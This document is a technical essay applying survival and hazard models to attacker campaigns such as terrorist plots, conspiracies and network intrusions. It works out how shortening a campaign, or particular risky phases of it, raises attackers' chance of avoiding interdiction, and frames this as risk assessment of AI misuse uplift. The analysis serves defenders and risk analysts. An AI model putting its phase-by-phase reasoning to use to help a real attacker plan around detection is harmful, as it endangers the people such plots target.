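# Survival and hazard models of how attackers drop out during a long campaign

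## What the model describes and how to set it up

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long something lasts before a particular event ends it. Medical researchers use it for patients and engineers use it for machines. Since about 2010, a handful of papers have applied it to terrorist plots, shared secrets and hacked websites. When it is applied to attackers, it measures how long a campaign lasts. A campaign is one continuous effort towards a single attack, starting with the first preparatory act and ending when the attackers complete the work or exit. An exit is any event that ends the campaign before completion. Authorities or defenders may stop it (interdiction), a participant may leave and expose or cripple it (defection), or the attackers may give up or turn to something else (abandonment).

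Risk analysts use these models to estimate how much likelier attackers are to complete a campaign if better tools or advice shorten it, for example from a year to six months. Part of the increase is unrelated to skill. A group that needs six months instead of twelve has half as much time in which its members might be arrested or fall out. The size of this effect depends on the rate at which campaigns end before completion, and on several definitions that the analyst has to fix before calculating anything.

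### Hazard and survival

Suppose that 5% of the campaigns still running exit each month. After one month 95% remain, after two months 90%, after six months 74%, and after twelve months 54% (0.95 to the power of twelve). Halving a campaign's length from twelve months to six therefore raises its chance of lasting to the end from 54% to 74%. Because the 5% applies only to campaigns still running, fewer exit each month, and the total after twelve months is 46% rather than 60%. Exits in the twelfth month are under 3% of the campaigns that began.

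The hazard, h, is the rate at which campaigns still running exit, per unit of time. *Attributing Hacks* (Liu, Smola and colleagues, 2016) fits a hazard model to hacked websites and defines the hazard in the standard way, as the chance that the event happens within the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet, divided by the length of the interval as that length shrinks towards zero. Adding up the hazard over the required duration T gives the cumulative hazard, H, which is hT when the hazard is constant. The survival probability, the chance of no exit before completion, is S = exp(-H). The algebra is the same in the website study, but the event there is the infection of a site, so a high hazard favours the attacker. Anyone borrowing a rate from such a study should check whether it describes the survival of the campaign or of the target.

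Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-hazard model to software agents working on tasks of different lengths. Ord points out that under this model, the chance of failing in the next moment does not depend on how far the agent has come. For a campaign, this means that a group in its eleventh month is exactly as likely to exit in the coming month as a group in its first. This is a strong assumption, since attackers may well become more careful or more conspicuous over time, so the constant rate is only a baseline. Ord also notes that the model is convenient because it gives the same answer however finely the work is divided.

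A campaign that lasts long enough can still fail. Technical success, p, is the chance that the work succeeds given that the campaign lasts, so the overall chance of success is P = p × S. With p at 30%, the twelve-month campaign above succeeds 16% of the time and the six-month one 22%. The product is exact only if p describes the campaigns that reach the end. If clumsy groups tend to both get caught and botch the work, a shorter campaign lets more of them reach the end, which lowers the average p among the groups that do so a little and makes 22% slightly too high.

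### Months or moments

The opening example counted in whole months. Its general form is S = (1 - q)^n, where q is the probability of exit in one period and n the number of periods. This matches exp(-hT) exactly when h = -ln(1 - q), which for q = 5% gives a hazard of 0.0513 a month. Many analysts skip the conversion and use q itself as the hazard. Over twelve months the shortcut does this:

| Exit probability per month (q) | (1 - q)^12 | exp(-12q) |
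|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| 5% | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| 20% | 6.9% | 9.1% |

The shortcut's proportional error is roughly nq²/2 when q is small. At 5% a month, this error is small compared with the uncertainty in the 5% estimate itself. At 20% a month, the shortcut overstates survival by about a third.

A bigger mistake is to forget that a hazard is a rate and has no upper limit. An exit probability of 20% a month corresponds to a hazard of about 2.7 a year, which is too high to be a probability. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates how long a large group can keep a secret when each member has a tiny yearly chance of leaking it. Its model puts the probability of at least one leak per unit of time in the exponent, as though it were a hazard. Since that probability cannot exceed 1, the model has even an enormous group leaking at most once per unit of time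 on average, and the result depends on the unit. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) counts in weeks and finds that a cover-up by some 2.1 million telecoms employees would have an even chance of exposure within 5 weeks. With the same risk per person expressed in years, the formula gives about 36 weeks. It is better to add up the individual hazards, which gives a little over 4 weeks in either unit.

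The 2016 paper also made an error about cumulative hazard that is easy to repeat. Where the number of conspirators shrinks over time, the paper multiplied the current hazard by the time elapsed instead of summing the hazard over time. One of its curves, for a secret shared by 5,000 people who gradually die off, rose to a 38% chance of exposure after 29 years and then declined, although the chance that a secret has already come out cannot fall. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the product with an integral, and every curve now only rises. The same check works on any model of this kind. If the chance of having exited by a given date ever falls as the date moves later, someone has multiplied the hazard by the time elapsed instead of summing it.

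### When the clock starts

Both h and T depend on when the campaign begins, and the possible start dates can be months apart. The earliest is when the attackers form the intention to attack. *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) measures each plot from the initial decision to pursue an act of terror. Courts rarely establish that date, so Kaplan used indictments and other public documents to give each plot an early and a late possible start. For a conspiracy that began in a California prison, the early date was 1 December 2004, because the leader told a recruit to assemble a team that month, and the late date was 19 May 2005, when another member began researching a target. The case ended on 31 August 2005, so it lasted either 273 or 104 days, depending on the start date used. The same method gives 489 or 269 days for a plot against the Fort Dix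 army base.

The first preparatory act is easier to date. In *Sequencing Terrorists’ Precursor Behaviors*, Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues (2021) used the American Terrorism Study, a database built mainly on US federal court records, to measure the time from preparatory acts to the attack. Half the planning cycles took 108 days or less, and the mean was 310 days. For plots that police broke up, they measured to the date of the planned attack. The figures are therefore a fair guide to required duration but a poor guide to how long plots run before an exit, because they include days that foiled plots never reached. Dividing the number of arrests by the total measured days would give too low a hazard.

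The first illegal act is a useful starting point because prosecutors try to date it. But it depends awkwardly on the law, since a meeting that was lawful when it took place can later become, as Smith and colleagues note, an overt act in a conspiracy charge. In computer intrusions, the natural starting point is first entry into the system. Defenders can sometimes reconstruct that moment from logs, but starting there leaves out whatever the intruders did beforehand.

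Starting the clock later also limits the sample to people who have persisted that long. Many people who form an intention never act on it, so a model that starts at intention will include a great deal of early abandonment. If the clock starts at the first illegal act, the sample leaves those people out, and the hazard for those who remain is weak evidence about people who dropped out earlier. For most assessments, the first preparatory act is the sensible compromise because it excludes idle talk but includes the months of learning and acquisition that better tools might shorten.

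The choice of starting point can greatly change the estimated risk of a leak. One of the scandals Grimes used to estimate this risk concerned unsound forensic work at the FBI. The secret lasted 66 years if counted from the founding of the laboratory, but only 6 if counted from when a scientist there began writing to superiors about the problem. The shorter period makes the estimated risk per person about twelve times as high. Grimes reasonably used the shorter period, since people can't conceal a flaw before anyone has noticed it.

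The hazard and the required duration have to be measured from the same start, whichever one the analyst picks. Suppose a campaign takes twelve months, four of talk and eight of illegal work, and a 5% monthly hazard was estimated from first illegal acts. Over the eight months of illegal work, that hazard leaves 66% of campaigns running. Applying it to all twelve months lowers the figure to 54%, only because it has been extended to four months of talk that it doesn't cover.

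### What counts as completion, and whose campaign it is

START, the University of Maryland's terrorism research consortium, coded 121 jihadist plots against the United States from 1993 to 2017 and distinguished outcomes that other datasets combine. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) counts a plot as completed if the perpetrators carried out their intended actions to the final stage, whether or not these had the intended physical effect, and as successful if it achieved the planned act. S measures completion in this sense, and p × S corresponds to success. The category of failed plots is less helpful because it includes both mechanical mistakes and changes of intention. A device that does not work belongs in p, while a change of heart before the end is abandonment and belongs in S, so anyone using the START figures would have to go back to the cases and split the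 category. Sixteen plots had an element of failure, and seven of those were also foiled by an intervention.

Smith and colleagues classify outcomes differently again, merging partial with full success and failed with foiled. Their failure rate of 42% across 550 incidents therefore mixes exits with technical failures, so putting it into S and then multiplying by p counts the technical failures twice. Kaplan's collection contains 28 plots that ended in arrest and 7 that reached an attempted or actual attack, but it leaves out plots that fizzled out by themselves. A hazard estimated from it therefore covers interdiction but not abandonment.

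The unit of analysis needs the same care. Kaplan began with court data on 846 defendants, most of them accused of offenses such as material support with no link to a specific plot. Combined with a second list of plots, these data yielded 35 plots. A rate per defendant is different from a rate per plot, and an analyst can learn very little about campaigns from arrests per person until someone has matched defendants to plots. Smith and colleagues use the incident as their unit, so a robbery that supplied explosives for three incidents counts three times. Such incidents can also end together when police arrest the group behind them, so they provide less information than the same number of independent incidents would.

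To calculate a campaign's risk from the risk to each person, the modeller has to decide which losses would end the campaign. Suppose four people each face a 2% monthly hazard of arrest, independently of one another. If any arrest ends the campaign, the hazards add to 8% a month and 38% of such campaigns last a year. If the campaign continues until all four are in custody, more than 99% last a year. Real groups fall between these two cases, since losing the one member with a scarce skill is worse than losing a driver, and one arrest often leads to the next.

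The evidence does not support simply multiplying by headcount. Smith and colleagues expected larger groups to fail more often, but 35% of incidents with four or more participants failed, compared with 49% of those by a single person. They suggest that several people can spread the suspicious acts among themselves. But the kinds of attacker also differed. Environmental groups mostly worked in cells and mounted simple attacks that usually succeeded, while plotters linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda mostly worked alone and failed about three times in four. The comparison does not control for ideology or difficulty, so it is better read as a reason not to multiply by headcount than as proof that working in a larger group reduces the risk of failure.

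### Detection is not yet interdiction

A campaign can continue after the authorities discover it. Of the 114 plots for which START could establish the stage of discovery, 61 were discovered when the plotters first communicated their intent. Only 13 of those ended at that stage. Another 21 continued until the plotters were trying to acquire the means, 14 until they had laid out a plan, 1 until practice and training, and 12 until the final stage of implementation, most of them with undercover officers supplying inert weapons. A model that treated discovery as the exit would record 61 exits at the first stage instead of 13.

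Whether the lag between detection and interdiction helps the attackers depends on what happens during it. In a sting it doesn't help them, because the officers control the outcome and the campaign is effectively over. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010), which treats plots as customers and undercover agents as servers, likewise assumes that agents always stop a detected plot in time. In its numerical example, 100 plots begin each year, each needs a year on average, 30 agents look for them, and interdiction follows detection after an average of three months. The agents stop 60% of the plots. If detected plots could still proceed to an attack during the lag, at the same average pace as the others, only 80% of them would be interdicted. With detection as frequent as before, the share of all plots stopped would fall to 48%.

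If interdiction comes a fixed L months after detection and the attackers keep working in the meantime, a detection in the last L months comes too late to stop the campaign. Survival is then S = exp(-h(T - L)), where h is now the hazard of detection. With a detection hazard of 0.05 a month and a three-month lag, a twelve-month campaign has a 64% chance of lasting, compared with 55% without the lag. For a six-month campaign, the figures are 86% and 74%. Detection cannot end a campaign that is no longer than the lag. A given lag therefore offsets a larger share of the detection risk when campaigns are short.

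In the network defence version, from Lohn (2019), *Defense in Depth*, the attacker needs time to find and break each layer of protection, and the defender needs time to detect a breach and then to repair it and expel the intruder. The defender holds if the number of layers times the attacker's time per layer exceeds the total time to detect and expel the intruder. Because the two delays are added together, a defender who cuts detection from five days to one gains little if expulsion still takes thirty. Published figures on intrusions usually give dwell time, the days between an intruder's entry and discovery, which covers only the first delay.

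*Terror Queues* also shows why an average duration can mislead. Plots in its example take a year on average but vary widely in length, and the numbers imply a detection hazard of about 1.5 a year. Forty per cent of the plots finish undetected, compared with exp(-1.5), or 22%, if every plot took exactly one year. The difference comes from the short plots, which are more likely to finish before they are detected. An analyst who knows only the mean of T should therefore try a range of values around it.

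### Several exits at once

A campaign can end by interdiction, defection or abandonment, and whichever comes first prevents the analyst from observing the others. Statisticians call these competing risks. Rodríguez (2001), in *Competing Risks*, uses the example of women fitted with an intrauterine device, who may stop using it because of accidental pregnancy, expulsion of the device, or removal for medical or personal reasons. Once a woman has the device removed, the analyst cannot observe whether it would later have failed.

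The total hazard is the sum of the hazards for each type of exit. If the monthly hazards are 0.030 for interdiction, 0.015 for abandonment and 0.005 for defection, the total is 0.050 a month. Over twelve months, S = exp(-0.050 × 12) = 54.9% of campaigns survive and 45.1% end. When the hazards are constant, each exit's share of those endings equals its share of the total hazard.

| Exit | Hazard per month | Chance within 12 months if it were the only exit | Chance within 12 months with all three present |
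|---|---|---|---|
| Interdiction | 0.030 | 30.2% | 27.1% |
| Abandonment | 0.015 | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| Defection | 0.005 | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Sum | 0.050 | 52.5% | 45.1% |

The sum of the third column is not a probability, because it counts some campaigns twice, such as those that police would have stopped in October had the members not given up in May. Over three years the same column would add to 124%. Each campaign has only one first exit, so the figures in the last column can be added, and they are the figures a complete record of campaigns would contain. Analysts make errors when they mistake one column for the other. For example, if 27.1% of recorded campaigns ended in interdiction within a year and an analyst solves for the hazard as though nothing else had been ending them, the result is 0.026 a month, which is too low by an eighth.

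Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, calls the probabilities in the last column crude and the others net, and proves that the crude probabilities do not determine the net ones. For example, each campaign might have one date on which the authorities would have stopped it if nothing else had ended it, and another on which its members would have given up. The records include only the earlier date and the reason the campaign ended. Tsiatis showed that for any pattern of first exits, some set of independent dates reproduces it exactly, even if the true dates are closely linked. A good fit from a model that assumes independent exits is therefore no evidence that the exits are independent. More records of the same kind would not help, because the proof already assumes that the crude probabilities are known exactly.

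The gap can be large. In one of Tsiatis's examples, two causes of death have hazards of 0.1 and 0.2 when each acts alone. They are modestly linked, in that individuals who would survive one for a long time tend to die early from the other. With only the first cause at work, the true chance of surviving ten units of time is 37%. Even a correct calculation from the observed deaths gives 14% if it assumes the causes are independent.

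This difficulty matters for attackers when something changes one exit and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a new source of help keeps discouraged groups at work, which removes abandonment from the table above. If the exits are independent, S rises from 54.9% to exp(-0.42), or 65.7%. But the people who used to give up may have been disorganised ones whom police would have caught anyway, or they may have given up because they sensed that police were close. In the extreme case, all of them now meet an arrest or a defection before the year is out, and S stays at 54.9%. Alternatively, they may have been cautious people who were hard to catch and quick to doubt. If all of them would otherwise have escaped, S reaches 68.4%. Limits of this kind go back to Peterson, whose work is the starting point for Bedford and Meilijson's *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each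 other*. First-exit records alone cannot narrow the range. The first explanation seems more natural for amateurs, which would make 65.7% too high for them, though this is a judgement about people and not a result from data.

Extra information can sometimes make the separate risks identifiable. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which measured characteristics of each case are enough to do this, for two standard families of model, but the analyst must assume that one of those families is right. With Kaplan's 30 datable plots and no record of the ones that fizzled out, few analysts of terrorism will be able to use the result. Interviews with people who gave up, or police files on groups that dissolved under surveillance, would provide more direct evidence.

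None of this affects the simple case of a shorter campaign. If a campaign now needs only six months, its survival probability is the share of old campaigns that were still running after six months, counting exits of every kind. This holds however the exits are linked, provided that working faster does not itself change the monthly risk.

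## Calculating the gain from a shorter campaign

With a constant hazard, the gain from a shorter campaign depends on two numbers: the cumulative hazard H of the original campaign, and the compression factor k, which is the old required duration divided by the new one. A job that took twelve months and now takes six has k = 2. The attackers face the same monthly hazard as before, but for T/k months instead of T, so the cumulative hazard falls to H/k and the survival probability rises to exp(-H/k). Dividing the new survival probability by the old one gives the success ratio:

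exp(-H/k) / exp(-H) = exp(H(1 - 1/k))

If the faster work is as good as the slower work, the probability of technical success, p, cancels out of this ratio, so the overall chance of success, p × S, rises by the same factor as S.

The exponent, H(1 - 1/k), is the monthly hazard times the number of months saved. At a 5% monthly exit probability, saving one month multiplies survival by 1/0.95, or 1.053, and saving six months multiplies it by 1.36. The ratio does not depend on the length of the original campaign. Cutting two years to eighteen months also multiplies survival by 1.36, although survival rises only from 29% to 40%. The ratio is also the same whichever six months the attackers save, as long as the hazard is the same in every phase.

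An analyst who has an estimate of S, but no separate estimates of h and T, can still calculate the gain, because exp(-H/k) equals S to the power 1/k. Halving the duration takes the square root of the survival probability, which raises it from 54% to 74%. Ord gives the same rule in reverse for software agents, where doubling the length of a task squares the chance of completing it.

Because ln S = -hT, cutting the duration by a small amount, such as 1%, raises survival by about H% of its current value, where H = hT. With H = 0.62 (5% a month for a year), finishing four days early raises survival from 54.0% to 54.4%. With H = 2.68 (20% a month), the same cut raises survival by 2.7% of its value, from 6.9% to 7.1%. Economists call this kind of number an elasticity. A 1% proportional improvement in technical success, p, always raises overall success by 1%, so attackers gain more from a 1% shorter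 schedule when H is above 1, which means that survival is below 37%. The approximation fails for large cuts. At H = 2.68, it gives a 134% increase in survival for halving the duration, when the true increase is 281%.

### Twelve months cut to six

The table applies the full formula to the same saving at three levels of risk.

| Exit probability per month | H over 12 months | Survival, 12 months | Survival, 6 months | Gain in percentage points | Success ratio |
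|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 89% | 94% | 5.5 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 54% | 74% | 19.5 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.68 | 7% | 26% | 19.3 | 3.8 |

With a monthly dropout rate of either 5% or 20%, shortening the campaign lets about 19 more out of 100 campaigns reach the end. At 5%, about 54 would have reached it anyway, so the number rises by a factor of 1.4. At 20%, only about 7 would have, so it rises by a factor of 3.8.

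The right figure for an assessment depends on what the analyst already knows. An analyst who knows how many campaigns begin should use the gain in percentage points, because multiplying it by the number of campaigns gives the number of extra completions. An analyst who knows only how many attacks have taken place should use the ratio. In a country with one completed attack a decade, a monthly exit probability of 5% implies that about two campaigns start each decade, and halving their length would produce 1.4 attacks a decade. A monthly exit probability of 20% implies that about fifteen start, most of them unseen, and halving their length would produce 3.8. Both measures give the same answer when both counts are known, but an analyst who has only one count can go badly wrong by using the measure suited to the other.

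Published assessments of AI misuse differ in the same way. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reports its result as an annual probability. In one scenario, the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, a gain of 0.85 percentage points or a ratio of 6.7. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares estimated total risk with a baseline and finds it higher in seven of nine scenarios. Its models calculate risk from the number of actors, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. When an analyst multiplies factors like these, a success ratio of 1.4 from shorter campaigns multiplies the whole product by 1.4, if the other factors stay the same. This is simple, but any error in the ratio carries over to the result, and the ratio is more sensitive to the hazard than the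 percentage-point gain is.

### Where the gain in points is largest

The gain in survival is exp(-H/k) - exp(-H), the share of the original campaigns that would have exited between the new finishing date and the old one. If the campaign is shortened from twelve months to six, only those that would have exited in months seven to twelve benefit.

The gain in percentage points from shortening a campaign from twelve months to six is negligible when the monthly exit probability is very low or very high. At 0.1% a month, 99.4% of campaigns last six months and 98.8% last twelve, so about six more campaigns in a thousand survive to the end. At 50% a month, more than 98% of campaigns have exited by the end of month six. Halving the duration then multiplies survival by 64, but only from 0.02% to 1.6%, a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

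To find the peak, set the derivative of the gain with respect to H to zero. This gives exp(-H) = exp(-H/k)/k, and rearranging gives exp(H(1 - 1/k)) = k. The peak is therefore at

H = ln k / (1 - 1/k)

The left side of the rearranged equation is the success ratio, so the ratio equals k at the peak. For k = 2, the peak is at H = 1.39, where survival doubles from 25% to 50%. Over twelve months, that value of H corresponds to an exit probability of 10.9% a month. Over 270 days, Kaplan's estimate of the mean duration of jihadist plots in the United States, it corresponds to about 14% a month.

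The 5% and 20% rows of the earlier table lie on opposite sides of this peak, yet their gains are nearly equal. When the campaign is halved, the gain equals the chance of lasting the first six months times the chance of exiting in the next six. That is 0.74 × 0.26 in the 5% row and 0.26 × 0.74 in the 20% row. The gains match this closely only because of the percentages chosen.

Larger savings move the peak towards riskier campaigns:

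| Compression factor k | H at the peak | Survival before | Survival after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.12 | 33% | 41% | 8 |
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 30% | 44% | 15 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 16% | 63% | 47 |
| 10 | 2.56 | 8% | 77% | 70 |

The peak moves slowly as the saving grows, from H = 1 for very small savings to H = 1.85 for a fourfold speed-up. Unless the saving is enormous, the attackers who gain the most percentage points are therefore those who currently have between a one-in-three and a one-in-six chance of lasting.

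The curve is also fairly flat near the top, so a rough estimate of the hazard is often enough to estimate the gain. Halving a campaign adds 20 to 25 percentage points to the survival probability whenever the original probability is between 8% and 52%. For a twelve-month campaign, this covers monthly exit probabilities from just over 5% to about 19%. An analyst who knows only that the hazard is in that range can still put the gain at 20 to 25 points, but the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.6.

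### The ceiling on the ratio

Survival cannot exceed 100%, so the success ratio cannot exceed 1/S, however fast the work becomes. For the three campaigns in the twelve-month table, the ceilings are 1.13, 1.85 and 14.6. At 5% a month, even cutting a year's work to an afternoon would not double the attackers' chance of lasting.

Epidemiologists meet the same limit when they compare the risk of disease in two groups. In *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, Chao, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that a baseline risk of 10% allows a ratio of at most 10, a baseline of 50% allows 2, and a baseline of 80% allows 1.25. They note that the usual formula for a confidence interval does not account for this ceiling. In one of their examples, all 18 people exposed to a hazard fall ill, against 7 of 18 who were not exposed. The ratio is 2.57, the maximum for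 that baseline, yet the 95% interval extends to 4.59. The ceiling is also uncertain because the sample is small. The interval for the baseline runs from 16% to 61%, which puts the ceiling between about 1.6 and 6. Chao, Wu and colleagues recommend checking reported ratios against the ceiling, and they repeat the standard advice to give absolute and relative effects together.

The most likely mistake with campaigns is to apply a ratio from one type of attacker to another. Applying the 3.8 in the 20% row to attackers who already have a 54% chance of lasting gives a survival probability of 206%. Smaller errors of this kind are more dangerous because the result stays below 100% and nobody notices. An analyst who wants to transfer a finding between groups should transfer k, then use it with the new group's own survival probability to calculate the ratio.

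The ceiling also has two parts, one for speed and one for skill. With p at 30% and S at 54%, the overall chance of success is 16%, so it can rise by a factor of at most 6.2. That limit is the product of 1/S (1.85), the most that faster work can contribute, and 1/p (3.3), the most that better work can contribute. If someone estimates that a new tool would triple these attackers' success, faster work can account for a factor of at most 1.85, and better work has to supply the rest.

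### Delay and detection

The survival probability depends on h and T only through their product, so doubling the hazard exactly cancels the effect of halving the required duration. More generally, if attackers become k times as fast, a defender has to multiply the hazard by k to keep the attackers' survival probability the same.

Doubling the hazard does not exactly double the monthly exit probability, though the difference is slight when the risk is low. A 5% probability rises to 9.75%, and a 20% probability rises to 36%. More importantly, the defender may control only part of the hazard, which makes doubling the total harder. In the earlier example of competing exits, interdiction accounted for 0.030 of a total hazard of 0.050 a month. If only interdiction responds to extra effort, its hazard has to rise to 0.080, about 2.7 times its old level, to double the total.

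A lag between detection and interdiction also breaks the symmetry. In the earlier example with a three-month lag, a twelve-month campaign is exposed for nine months and has a 64% chance of lasting. Halving the campaign cuts the exposure to three months, so the defender has to triple the detection hazard to bring the chance back down to 64%. Shortening the lag would also help, and may be cheaper in practice.

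Lohn derives the same trade-off for layered network defences, assuming that intruders cover their tracks and defenders can catch them only at the layer they are working on. The chance of staying undetected is exp(-λτn), where λ is the detection rate, τ is the time needed to get through each layer and n is the number of layers. (One intermediate equation in the paper lacks the minus sign in the exponent, but the final formula is right.) Raising any one of the three by a given percentage reduces this chance by the same amount. Doubling λ alone, for instance, reduces it as much as raising all three by about 26%.

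Lohn nevertheless advises defenders to increase all three together, because the value of one more layer depends on the other two. An extra layer adds only an hour of exposure if intruders pass it in an hour, and none if nobody monitors it. The formula does not account for cost. An organisation that already has good monitoring may find it much cheaper to slow intruders down than to improve detection further, while one with strong barriers but no one reading the logs may find the opposite.

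### The longest campaign with a given chance of lasting

The formula can also run backwards. If an analyst picks a survival probability S\*, the longest campaign that still has that chance of lasting is

T = ln(1/S\*) / h

With S\* at 50% this is the half-life, 0.693/h, which NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, lists as the median. The mean time to exit is longer, 1/h, and 63% of campaigns have exited by then. In months, the limits are:

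| Exit probability per month | 50% chance of lasting | 80% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.0 | 22.2 | 10.5 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The columns keep the same proportions in every row because, as Ord shows, the duration that gives a success probability of p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the duration that gives a probability of q. For an 80% chance of success, a campaign can last about a third of the half-life. For 90% it can last about a seventh, and for 99% about a seventieth. Attackers who insist on high reliability therefore need very short campaigns, even when the monthly risk looks modest.

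This section uses Ord's paper only for the arithmetic. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the suggestion that AI agents fail at a constant rate (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). Zhao (2026) showed that curves of success against task length cannot by themselves establish whether the rate within a task is constant or falling (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*). These papers don't affect the algebra, but they give no reason to think that human campaigns have a constant hazard.

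The same proportions appear in Grimes's work on secrets. For a cover-up involving only public health bodies, Grimes calculated that the chance of exposure reaches 50% after 171 weeks, 75% after 342 weeks and 95% after 740 weeks. These are one, two and 4.3 half-lives. In the earlier paper, Grimes calculated how many people could keep a secret with no more than a 5% chance of exposure, given a yearly risk of about four in a million per person: 2,531 people for 5 years, 1,257 for 10 and 251 for 50. Multiplying people by years gives close to 12,600 each time, so halving the number of conspirators roughly doubles the time available, just as halving the hazard does. These figures assume a constant number of people, a case that the later correction left unchanged.

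The speed-up factor k needed to reach a target survival probability S\* is the logarithm of the current survival probability S divided by the logarithm of the target: k = ln S / ln S\*. A twelve-month campaign with a 5% monthly risk of exit would have to run 5.8 times as fast to have a 90% chance of lasting, but only about twice as fast to have a 74% chance. This calculation is useful for checking claims about new tools, since even a dramatic-sounding time saving may leave attackers with a substantial risk of exit.

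### When campaigns vary in length

The calculations so far treat T as a fixed number. If it varies from one campaign to the next, halving its average helps attackers less than the formula predicts. In Kaplan's queueing model, the time a plot needs follows an exponential distribution, and a plot finishes undetected with probability 1/(1 + H), where H is the detection hazard times the mean duration. With H = 1.5, as in Kaplan's example, halving every plot's required time raises this probability from 40% to 57%, a ratio of 1.4. With a fixed duration and the same H, the probability would rise from 22% to 47%, a ratio of 2.1. The gain is smaller when durations vary because short plots were likely to finish anyway and very long ones are likely to fail even at half the length.

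The peak hardly moves, from H = 1.39 to H = 1.41, but it falls from 25 percentage points to 17. Under this distribution the ratio cannot exceed k, whatever the hazard. Real campaigns probably fall between the two cases, because most kinds of work have some minimum duration, which an exponential distribution ignores. An analyst could reasonably calculate both cases and treat the results as a range.

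Kaplan's model also allows for the limited number of agents, who cannot look for new plots while they are busy with one they have found. If all plots become twice as fast, agents detect fewer of them in time, so about 18 of the 30 agents are free to search, up from 15. This raises the detection hazard from 1.5 to 1.8 a year. As a result, 52% of the shorter plots finish undetected, compared with 57% under a fixed hazard. The gain shrinks in this way only when attackers in general speed up. If one group speeds up alone, it has no noticeable effect on how busy the agents are and keeps the full gain.

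### A quick test

At most, a time saving could raise survival to 100%, which would add p × (1 - S) to the chance of success. This maximum gain is worth calculating before building a model. If it would not change the assessment, duration can be left out. If it would, the next step is to estimate k and calculate the actual gain, p × (S^(1/k) - S).

Halving the campaign's length gives a gain of more than five percentage points, before multiplying by p, when S is between about 0.3% and 90%, or H is between roughly 0.1 and 6. In a twelve-month campaign, this range corresponds to monthly exit probabilities from about 1% to nearly 40%, so duration is usually worth at least a rough calculation unless p is very small. When S is above 90%, duration can be ignored for most purposes. When S is below 0.3%, the gain in points is small but the ratio is about 19 or more, and duration still belongs in the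 model if the assessment starts from a count of past attacks or if a single success would be catastrophic.

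## Finding which saved months matter

With a constant hazard, a saved month is worth the same wherever in the campaign it falls. Real campaigns are likely to have some phases that are much riskier than others, and then the value of a saved month depends on which phase it comes from. To allow for this, the analyst gives each phase its own hazard, h_i, and its own duration, T_i, and adds up the products:

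H = Σ h_i T_i

Rodríguez's *The Piece-Wise Exponential Model* derives the same sum for any process whose hazard is constant within each interval. A few intervals are often enough to approximate a hazard that varies smoothly. Rodríguez replaces a smoothly declining hazard with four flat steps, and the resulting survival curve is indistinguishable from the original.

Suppose a campaign has a quiet phase of eight months with a hazard of 0.01 a month, then an exposed phase of four months with a hazard of 0.10 a month. These hazards correspond to monthly exit probabilities of about 1% and 10%.

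| Change | Months saved | H | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.48 | 62% |
| Halve the quiet phase | 4 | 0.44 | 64% |
| Halve the exposed phase | 2 | 0.28 | 76% |
| Remove the quiet phase | 8 | 0.40 | 67% |

Halving the exposed phase saves the fewest months but raises survival the most, even more than removing the quiet phase altogether. An analyst who knew only the average hazard, 0.04 a month, would rank the two halvings in the wrong order, predicting 73% survival for halving the quiet phase and 67% for halving the exposed one.

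Studies of where AI could help attackers tend to look at how much time and effort each phase takes. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind used incident timelines and expert estimates to find the phases where time, effort or lack of knowledge holds attackers back. This helps show where a tool might save time, but a slow phase isn't necessarily a risky one for the attacker. In the example, the quiet phase takes two-thirds of the time and carries a sixth of the risk. A survival model therefore needs each phase's hazard as well as its duration, and should rank phases by the product of the two, h_i T_i.

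The analyst also has to decide whether the hazard depends on the stage of the work or on the time since the campaign began. Rodríguez puts the boundaries between hazard rates at fixed times since the start, whereas in the table they move when the work speeds up. If the hazard of 0.10 applied from the ninth month onwards because an investigation had been building since the first day, saving any four months would remove all of that risk, and survival would rise to 92%.

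Records of plots give some idea of when the exposure occurs. In the American Terrorism Study, Smith and colleagues found that 44% of known preparatory acts took place in the last month before the attack or its planned date, and 67% in the last ninety days. *A Look at Terrorist Behavior*, a 2008 article by Smith based on 60 US cases, also describes a flurry of activity in the final day or so. If the risk in a twelve-month campaign followed the same pattern, the last month would carry more of it than the first nine months combined. Saving six of the first nine months would raise survival from 54% to about 62%, compared with 74% under a constant hazard.

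Acts cluster in the final month partly because the data mix long and short plots, and a plot that lasts ten days has all its acts in that month. The median act came 11 days before the attack for environmental groups and 276 days before it for far-left ones. It therefore isn't safe to assume that nearly half the risk in a long campaign falls in the final month.

### Work that does not move the finishing date

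Making one task much faster may not shorten the campaign. Suppose a campaign has three months of initial work, then two strands that run side by side, one lasting six months and the other four, and then three months of final work. It takes twelve months, because the final work can't start until both strands are done. Project managers call the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date the critical path. Halving the four-month strand saves no time, because it is not on that path. Halving the six-month strand saves only two months, because the final work must still wait for the four-month strand. If the chance of dropping out is 5% a month, those two months raise the chance of lasting the whole campaign from 54% to 60%.

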